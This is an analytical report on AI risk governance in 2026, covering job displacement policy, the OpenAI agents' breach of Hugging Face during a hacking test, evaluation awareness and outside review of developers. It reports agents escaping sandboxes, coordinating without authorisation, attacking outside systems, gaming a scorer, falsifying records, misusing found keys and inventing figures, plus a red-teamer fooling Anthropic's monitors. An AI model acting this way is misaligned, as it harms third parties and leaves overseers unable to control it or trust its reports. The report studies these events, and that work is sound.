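Amodei accepts that machines have often raised demand for workers even when they did most of a job. If a machine did 90 per cent of the work, people could concentrate on the other 10 per cent and produce ten times as much. He expects AI to be different because it is improving quickly, can do many kinds of mental work, and is trained by developers who target the weaknesses of each previous model. In the formula above, *a* would keep rising towards 1 in many occupations at once, so a displaced analyst could not easily move into law. This is a good argument about what could happen,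 but its timing depends on a forecast that AI will soon be better than people at almost everything.

He proposes better data, encouraging customers to do more with the same staff, support for displaced employees, philanthropy and progressive taxation as remedies, but does not propose holding back a model.

Anthropic's policies follow the same division. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* contains one proposal that would let governments block dangerous deployments and a separate one on workers and the economy. The economic proposal (Anthropic, 2026) sets thresholds, but they are levels of US unemployment, and it is the government that has to respond to them.

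| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 per cent, with workers changing jobs rapidly | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, tax credits for companies that retrain and keep staff |
| 2 | About 10 per cent | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, rules and incentives that slow displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; perhaps a universal basic income and new taxes, which Anthropic does not yet advocate |

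A capability threshold is meant to give warning before harm occurs, whereas by the time unemployment reaches 10 per cent, millions of people have already lost their jobs and the models responsible may have been on sale for years. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by recommending a government unit to look for early signs of job losses, and by asking for rules that would make AI companies, including Anthropic, report on their effects on the workforce.

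Anthropic would support rules on the pace of job displacement at the second tier if they applied to everyone, because a company that slowed down alone would "cede the market" to the rest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy promises to delay a highly capable model when Anthropic has a clear lead, which is when it would lose least by acting alone, but the company makes no similar promise about jobs.

Anthropic's experts disagree about how urgent the risk to jobs is. In *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?*, McCrory (2026) asks why AI has not raised unemployment, and points out that AI does not yet systematically handle every task in any job. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei sees the stable employment figures as the period before a severe shock, while McCrory sees them as normal adjustment. McCrory concedes that standard economic models allow for something like Amodei's scenario if AI begins to automate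 innovation. Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for automated AI research, so crossing it would also be a warning about jobs, although the policy does not treat it as one.

OpenAI has published less about what it would do. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) name accelerating the economy as one of the company's three main goals, while "working to ensure the gains are widely shared". They give no measure of job losses and don't say what level would worry them. They want an international organisation that could slow frontier development so that society's resilience can keep pace, and they define resilience broadly enough to include adapting to disruption.

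### Would mass job loss meet OpenAI's five criteria?

OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories can help test whether leaving out job losses is reasonable. Suppose the risk is that AI raises US unemployment from 5 to 10 per cent within a few years.

Mass job loss meets OpenAI's **plausible** criterion, which requires an identifiable causal path to severe harm but not a high probability. Employers could buy AI instead of hiring people, faster than displaced workers could find other jobs. Amodei and McCrory disagree about how likely this is, but both can describe how it would happen.

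Job loss currently fails OpenAI's **measurable** criterion, which requires capability tests that closely track the potential for harm. GDPval and GDPx measure relevant abilities, but a higher score does not always mean a greater threat to jobs. A model that does 60 per cent of an administrator's work might make administrators cheap enough for many more companies to employ them, while one that does 100 per cent would not. By comparison, a model that is better at hacking nearly always increases what an attacker can do.

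Job loss probably meets OpenAI's "severe" criterion, which is "hundreds of billions of dollars" of economic damage. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so the rise in unemployment would put another 8.5 million out of work. At $60,000 each, they would lose about $510 billion a year in pay. The criterion does not mention offsetting gains, though one could argue that lost pay is not economic damage if total output rises and the money goes to shareholders and customers instead.

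A risk meets OpenAI's "net new" criterion if the outcome could not have occurred "as described", at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. Job loss fails this criterion if the risk is defined simply as high unemployment, because recessions have caused 10 per cent unemployment without AI. It meets the criterion if the risk is defined as cheap, general automation, since no employer could have bought software in 2021 that did most kinds of office work.

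**Instantaneous or irremediable.** Job losses that build up over years are not instantaneous, and governments have remedies such as unemployment insurance, retraining and taxation. Job loss therefore doesn't meet this criterion either, at least at 10 per cent. It is less clear whether it does at Anthropic's third tier, where the company is unsure which policies would work. Remedies also have to work in practice, and Anthropic points out that many US states took months to deliver emergency unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

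Mass job loss therefore meets two of the five criteria fairly clearly, meets a third on one interpretation, and fails the other two. Failing those two is enough to exclude it under OpenAI's rules.

The difficulty of measuring economic risk is a good reason not to base a release threshold on a test score, but a weaker reason not to assess the risk at all. OpenAI's governance framework includes harmful manipulation, although the company has no tiers for it and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. OpenAI could also monitor hiring and wages in the occupations where customers use its models most, as Anthropic has begun to do.

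Unemployment can be remedied, which is a good reason to give priority to dangers that nobody could reverse, such as an engineered pandemic. But governments are responsible for the remedies and need time to prepare them. A developer that knows its next model is much better at office work has information that would help governments prepare, even if it has no duty to withhold the model.

The five criteria do not capture another reason for excluding job losses. A developer can often remove a model's help with cyberattacks and leave the rest of the product intact, but no filter can separate a spreadsheet that leads to someone losing a job from one that doesn't, because the customer is paying for the same ability that threatens the job. The developer's main remaining safeguard would be to sell less of the product or sell it more slowly.

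### Structural risk and the decision to release

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "structural risk" for harm that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. The network company that cut its administrators from ten to two is an example. The agent followed its instructions, the manager made a lawful decision, and a rival's agent could have done the same work, so no single change would have saved such jobs across the industry. Their paper names structural risks but focuses on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment.

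Testing one model is the wrong way to assess a structural harm, but a single developer may still influence that harm. If one company's model were a year ahead of every other, the timing of its release could decide when thousands of employers automated a particular job. As competitors catch up, the harm becomes more structural because it depends less on any one company's decisions.

How developers classify a risk affects whether they restrict a model because of it. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general release and OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced functions because of cyber findings. No developer appears to have publicly delayed or restricted a model because of a finding about jobs or wages.

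In response to its October findings on junior hiring, Anthropic set up an internal warning system for jobs at risk, moved employees into other roles, and called for government retraining and income support. OpenAI, by contrast, uses its economic test in marketing. In November, it cited GPT-6.2 Astra's higher score on GDPval v2 as a reason for customers to buy the model.

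## Was the Hugging Face breach misuse or loss of control?

Investigators traced the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face to two OpenAI models within days, but people still disagree about what kind of failure it was. It fits OpenAI's definition of loss of control, but not the stricter one that Bengio and colleagues use. It was not misuse in the usual sense, because nobody used the models to attack Hugging Face.

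### What the agents did

In July OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well several models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, and intended each to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent.

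About 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of the agents reached the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

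Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents soon worked out how to generate this text without hacking their target, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they got it.

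METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' work. METR warns that these motives are often hard to separate, and OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for answers. The attack was unnecessary, since the text the agents already had would have earned full marks without it. OpenAI had not included the check they were worried about.

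METR read the agents' written reasoning and found many statements that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this, noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, and decided to continue. A few agents refused. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Early accounts had suggested that the agents had little idea they were doing anything wrong. In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

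METR's percentages are rough because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained small entries that agents had falsified. The passages of reasoning METR quotes are stronger evidence than its percentages, because the investigators could check them directly.

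### Which definitions does it meet?

Misuse requires a malicious user, and the breach did not involve one. OpenAI's staff told the models to hack, but only a practice target and only through a specified flaw. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

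The breach still has a lot in common with misuse. The agents did the damage using offensive cyber abilities, and OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test. METR thinks those classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Safeguards designed to stop criminals might therefore have stopped the agents, even though no criminal was directing them.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) counts a model that evades its developer's controls as a loss of control, and these agents did so repeatedly. Under the stricter definition, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI stopped the active tests soon after an alert on 19 July, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI regained control in about ten days, though it had to rebuild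 a cluster.

OpenAI's public wording is more cautious than its framework. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned" and treats the breach as a "warning shot" that loss-of-control incidents are possible, which suggests that the company does not count the breach itself as loss of control. A month earlier, Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) had called it that without reservation.

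| Document | Closest category | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Loss of control | Yes. The models evaded their developer's controls |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Cybersecurity | Yes, as evidence of ability |
| Same document | Undermining safeguards; long-range autonomy | Yes, but these are research categories without thresholds |
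| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Cyber | Poorly. The critical level concerns help for attackers |
| Same document | Misalignment, tracked level | Yes, as evidence that a model can get around basic oversight |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Partly. The agents reached an AI company's research systems, but they were trying to pass a test |
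| EU code of practice (2025) | Loss of control | Probably. OpenAI could not reliably direct the models |
| California, SB 53 (September 2025) | Catastrophic risk | Only in part. The models evaded control, but no reported harm comes near the law's threshold |

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought the models might have crossed into a category for which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development. In version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company has since begun to rewrite, that would be the Critical threshold. The agents found unknown flaws and attacked a real company without human help, which supports the experts' view. But they also used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and the Critical cyber threshold refers to many hardened systems. OpenAI evidently disagreed with the experts, since it later described Astra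 as its first Critical model.

Version 2 also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of any model rated High for cybersecurity. It isn't obvious that a test counts as "use", even one with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule that clearly covered tests might have prevented the breach.

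### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control" partly because they shift blame away from the company. She gave her fuller case in an interview for PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* (2026). In an extract from the AI Now Institute, she blames OpenAI for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" and argues that talk of autonomous machines excuses the company while making its models look extremely powerful. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a similar point in remarks reported by Governance Intelligence, saying that people decided to switch off the safeguards.

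OpenAI's account supports much of this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents crashed the software service in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders handling the incident understood the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, by thezvi, quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

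Khlaaf is also right that faulty rewards contributed. During training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

Faulty rewards do not fully explain the agents' behaviour. An agent trying only to maximise its score could have submitted the hidden text days earlier. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised cooperation came from training models to work together. That would still be a fault in training, but a more complicated one than a faulty reward.

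The main reply to Khlaaf is that loss of control covers this kind of unauthorised pursuit of a goal. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute said that "the AI itself was the attacker", according to Common Dreams. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the breach evidence that a capable agent will sometimes override its instructions to reach an objective, and METR's later report bears this out. Neither argument requires the model to be malicious or to want its freedom.

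One can accept this reply and still hold OpenAI responsible. A driver who never has the brakes checked can lose control of a car and be to blame for the crash. Khlaaf's objection therefore works better against "rogue", which suggests the machine simply turned on its makers, than against "loss of control", which leaves open who was at fault.

OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers. OpenAI's choices about the test mattered a great deal, as Khlaaf and Cools argue. But the result also shows that the behaviour is a propensity, which developers can measure and reduce, so calling it misalignment has some practical use.

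### Other incidents and a simulation

In Anthropic's three break-ins, which contributed to its higher misalignment rating in August, models also acted outside their authorised scope. These break-ins are weaker evidence that a model can escape containment, because Anthropic's models already had internet access by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them.

Another OpenAI episode involved far less hacking. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode. A framework that covers only serious cyber harm would probably exclude this episode.

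Incidents like these show what models can do, but not how often they would do it. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that frequency in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the assigned task.

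This is evidence of misalignment, since there was no malicious user and the attacks were outside the assigned task. Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, but the rate counts only attacks carried out, so Astra may have tried more often or may have been better at completing them. The result is also weak evidence of how often the public version would do this, because that version runs with its classifiers on.

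### Was the breach reported to a regulator?

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. In its August account, OpenAI says it notified Hugging Face and then the public, but does not mention notifying a regulator. OpenAI may still have filed a report in California, where incident reports are confidential.

California's law probably did not require one. Nobody was reported hurt, and the public broadcaster KQED notes that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's separate rule on deception is harder to apply, because it exempts only tests designed to elicit deception.

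OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers, and it is unclear whether that would count as deceiving the developer.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. This argument fits the unreleased research model well but is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

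OpenAI ran into a similar classification problem internally. It acknowledges in its technical report that the behaviour of AI agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding can require several specialist teams. The company is adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident plan. Triggers will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, so staff would not have to wait for evidence of serious harm before responding.

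OpenAI's public disclosure framework, announced in September 2026, also classifies events by behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes it as a framework for misalignment, so it would cover the Hugging Face breach whether or not the breach was also a loss of control. Any employee can flag an incident and ask OpenAI to publish it, but technical staff decide. A report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the incident and what the company will do next.

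OpenAI published reports of six other incidents with the framework, most of them much less serious than the Hugging Face breach. In one, a model looking for earnings figures found access keys online and used them without permission, then made up the figures when it still couldn't get them. In another, an unreleased model edited the summaries it relied on to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. California's rule on injuries would not cover cases like these, so the voluntary framework could reveal problems much earlier. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it warns that the six do not show how often its models are misaligned.

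## Can loss of control be evaluated as rigorously as misuse?

Loss of control cannot yet be evaluated as rigorously as misuse. The gap is widest for propensity, which is whether a model would try to get past its overseers. Evaluators can assess more rigorously whether it could succeed, because that is a question about ability. Misuse estimates are also less rigorous than they look when they extend from what a model can do to what criminals will do with it.

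### What a clean result is worth

Suppose evaluators give the network agent from the first section 10,000 chances to copy itself without permission, and it never does. If the true rate is p per chance, the probability of seeing no copying in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Seeing no copying in 10,000 trials therefore rules out a rate above 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The agent could still copy itself 300 times if a company then gave it a million similar tasks.

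This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the Hugging Face breach, a model's rate of attempted attacks could be more than a hundred times lower in the customer set-up. Neither rate is the model's "true" propensity. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bench-2-CoP* that the EU's code of practice treats context separately, as "affordances", meaning what a model's setting enables or encourages. An evaluator has to sample settings as well as behaviour, and nobody can list all the settings where customers will use a model next year.

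Even an accurate rate would not give the probability of a catastrophe. Most unauthorised copies would probably do little harm, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate how often one would do great harm. Developers have no agreed way to convert the rate into a probability of catastrophe, so Anthropic assesses the factors in its risk formula in words.

### Models that recognise tests

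In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported on how often models recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run.

How much this distorts test results depends on the share of tests the model recognises. Call that share r, and suppose the model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. Its true rate of misbehaviour is then the observed rate divided by 1 − r. If r is 20.6 per cent, the true rate is about 1.3 times the observed rate. If r is 90 per cent, the true rate is ten times the observed rate, and 10,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 1,000 unrecognised ones. If the model recognises every test, clean results are no evidence of how it behaves in real use. The error at the 2025 level would have been tolerable, but the trend was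 worrying.

Researchers now study this awareness as an ability in its own right. *EvalDetectBench* (September 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure it in frontier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers both how models represent the awareness internally and whether they put it into words. An evaluator who counts only written remarks will miss a model that recognises a test without writing so. Nayan and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation awareness "is not one capability". If that is right, a single figure such as 20.6 per cent may not apply to other models or other kinds of test.

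A model could also recognise a hacking test and deliberately do badly, but evaluators can counter this by training the model on the task until its ability shows. They can't measure propensity this way, because training a model to reveal its inclinations may change them.

### What evaluators can show

One response to these problems is to assess whether a model could cause serious harm undetected, rather than what its goals are. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a method for doing this with a developer's internal agents. People can test directly whether such harm would go undetected by playing the part of the agent.

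In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to disable or fool part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR (2026) reports that the researcher succeeded with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, presumably because a model has to do much of its planning in writing that monitors can read. In October, METR announced that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on the same exercise at OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities.

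This test is almost as rigorous as a cyber test, since the tester either gets past the monitor or doesn't. A reassuring result no longer holds once a model learns to plan without writing its plan down, just as a cyber result no longer holds once the next model is better at hacking.

Another reply is that a safety case can combine several weak pieces of evidence. If two independent checks would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, both would miss it one time in a hundred. But if both checks depend on the model not recognising a test, they will tend to fail together, and the second adds little. The best combinations therefore use different kinds of evidence. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" on whether the results could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the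 review caught many cases of cheating but helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The two checks could fail for different reasons, the review because the model's reasoning hid its aims and the checklist because the company was mistaken.

Real incidents also supply data that evaluators did not have before 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a hacking test and misbehaved anyway, so a model's awareness of a test does not always make it look safer than it is. This effect is probably strongest when the model can tell that the test is about its conduct. Incidents cannot be used to calculate how often models misbehave, because nobody publishes a count of comparable runs in which nothing happened.

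The last reply is that misuse estimates rest on judgement too. Cyber tests measure ability well, but evaluators still have to judge the uplift or likely harm from the results. Evaluators of misuse still have an advantage, because they can draw on a long record of cyberattacks by human criminals, while the record of models escaping control starts more or less in 2026.

### How much do public benchmarks cover?

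Prandi and colleagues tried to measure the gap in public testing. They had a language model match each of 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to the capabilities and propensities in the EU's code, after checking the method against 597 questions labelled by human experts.

On average, the benchmarks devoted 61.6 per cent of their relevant questions to the tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) and 31.2 per cent to unreliable performance. They contained no questions on three capabilities central to loss of control: evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development.

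The choice of benchmarks made a result of zero likely. About 89 per cent of the questions came from two sets, one on general knowledge and one on social bias. All six benchmarks use questions and answers, and none lets a model act on a computer, so they can't show that a model can copy itself to a server or take over a corporate network. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks, and their count, from August 2025, does not cover the private tests that developers and outside evaluators run. Their result is good evidence that a company can't satisfy the EU's code with popular benchmarks alone, which is all they claim. It is much weaker evidence of how developers divide their effort between loss of control and misuse.

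### Independent gradings

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered the evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then assigned grades for each area, choosing their own weights, and the Institute averaged them. These are the grades in the areas closest to evaluation:

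| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" is the area closest to loss of control. It covers a company's strategy for existential risk, internal monitoring and controls, technical safety research and support for outside research. It was the weakest area across the industry. The panel objected that methods such as reading a model's chain of thought can reveal a problem without stopping it.

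These grades do not show that companies neglect loss of control. The panel graded against absolute standards, so a company that tried hard at an unsolved problem could still get a D. The Institute also praises Anthropic's tests for scheming and autonomous research as solid. Its indicators include whether a company answered the Institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the score partly depends on the company's attitude to the Institute's concerns. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey. The grades do not reflect the Hugging Face breach because the evidence stops in early June.

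The research group SaferAI grades the frameworks themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The low scores for defining risk tolerance mentioned earlier come from this review. The method is more detailed than the Institute's and easier to repeat, but it grades what companies have written down, so a developer could score well while doing poor testing, or the reverse.

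### What METR could see

METR has gone further than either grader because companies have let it see unpublished evidence. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and one it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version.

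METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that some parts needed more analysis. According to PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, METR worried that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected. Both concerns are relevant to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined its own tests.

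The two organisations disagreed more sharply about automated AI research. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for that risk. METR kept this verdict in an updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, even with access to more non-public material. METR objected to Anthropic's argument for the rating, which could still be correct. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi similarly says that METR, in a review, questioned a risk report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

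METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. They redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR's next major study, conducted between 12 August and 29 October, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It used data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

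Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but a second reviewer with the same access could still check METR's reasoning without publishing anything sensitive.

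### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

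Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling, probably related to automation. In August the company had found no clear signs of a doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after reading the November report that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis under its policy.

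The confidence interval includes values above and below 2, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the rate of progress has doubled. The baseline is also open to dispute. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger, while Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at double the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. This part of loss of control has the most numerical evidence, yet informed people still disagree about whether a model developer has passed its own threshold.

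Some of the disagreement comes from timing and access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's findings drew on three recent unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old rate of progress, which is how Anthropic has described it. The unreleased models make a continuing acceleration look more likely, which outsiders could not have learned from published test scores.

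### Who chooses the reviewer?

Most of this access depends on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review in some circumstances, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that in version 3.0 (February 2026) Anthropic otherwise promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public reviews.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders working inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. McCandlish says that METR's study of AI acceleration began well before that commitment and is separate from it. The study is therefore better evidence of what embedded evaluators could find than of whether the companies are keeping their promise. It also suggests that evaluators need to stay long enough to see models that finish training after they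 arrive, and that they need some right to publish conclusions the company dislikes, with enough evidence for others to judge them.

The independence of reviewers is a further concern. Anthropic also gave METR eight weeks to investigate four incidents in which its models had hacked outside systems. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that METR grew out of an organisation led by a former colleague and housemate of Amodei. Such ties are worth disclosing, but METR's rejection of Anthropic's argument in May is strong evidence against the idea that it approves whatever the company writes. Anthropic's control over who reviews it and what they may publish is a more serious limit on independence.

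### Immature science or low priority?

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except for self-improvement. Google used the same label for misalignment until version 3.1 of its framework (April 2026). Immature science seems to be responsible for some parts of the problem, and low priority for others.

Immature science explains most of the missing measurements. Both companies apply the label to harmful manipulation, a form of misuse, as well as to loss of control. Evaluation awareness is an obstacle that more money would not quickly remove. Anthropic has published more on misalignment than its policy required, but did not persuade METR that its case on automated research was adequate. METR has had difficulties too, as its understanding of what might slow AI progress changed several times during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, and thezvi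 reports that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration.

Low priority better explains the missing safeguards, because several failures in 2026 could have been fixed without new science. OpenAI could have extended the monitoring it already used on coding agents to its hacking tests. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July only after events at OpenAI led it to check old records. In July the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, giving its staff broad access to a model. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

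Other evidence that developers give loss of control low priority is more ambiguous. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's policy had come into force mainly for misuse, but that was partly because no model had yet reached its thresholds for automated research. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi writes that Robinson worries mostly about everyday failures, not existential risk, so Robinson's account is stronger evidence of general carelessness than of neglect of loss of control in particular.

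A developer can adopt a firm safeguard without a precise threshold. For example, a company can monitor every agent with access to its training systems, regardless of test results, even though nobody can yet say how deceptive a model must be before it becomes dangerous. OpenAI introduced its August monitoring rule within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, without first working out how to measure propensity.

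## Should governments give loss of control the same priority as misuse and job losses?

In late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on AI development, mainly because they feared that people could lose control of AI. Governments have to weigh those calls against dangers with a longer record, since criminals already use AI and there are signs that it is making entry-level work harder to find. Giving loss of control the same priority would mean making rules about it comparably binding and giving it comparable expert staff and legislative time, even though evaluators can't measure it as well as they can measure hacking skill.

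### The case for equal or higher priority

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists among AI's risks loss of control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. But both of his reasons for slowing down concern control. One is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, chiefly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face breach. He concedes that the breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but argues that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a personal judgement, but people can check by September 2027 whether agents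 have become that capable.

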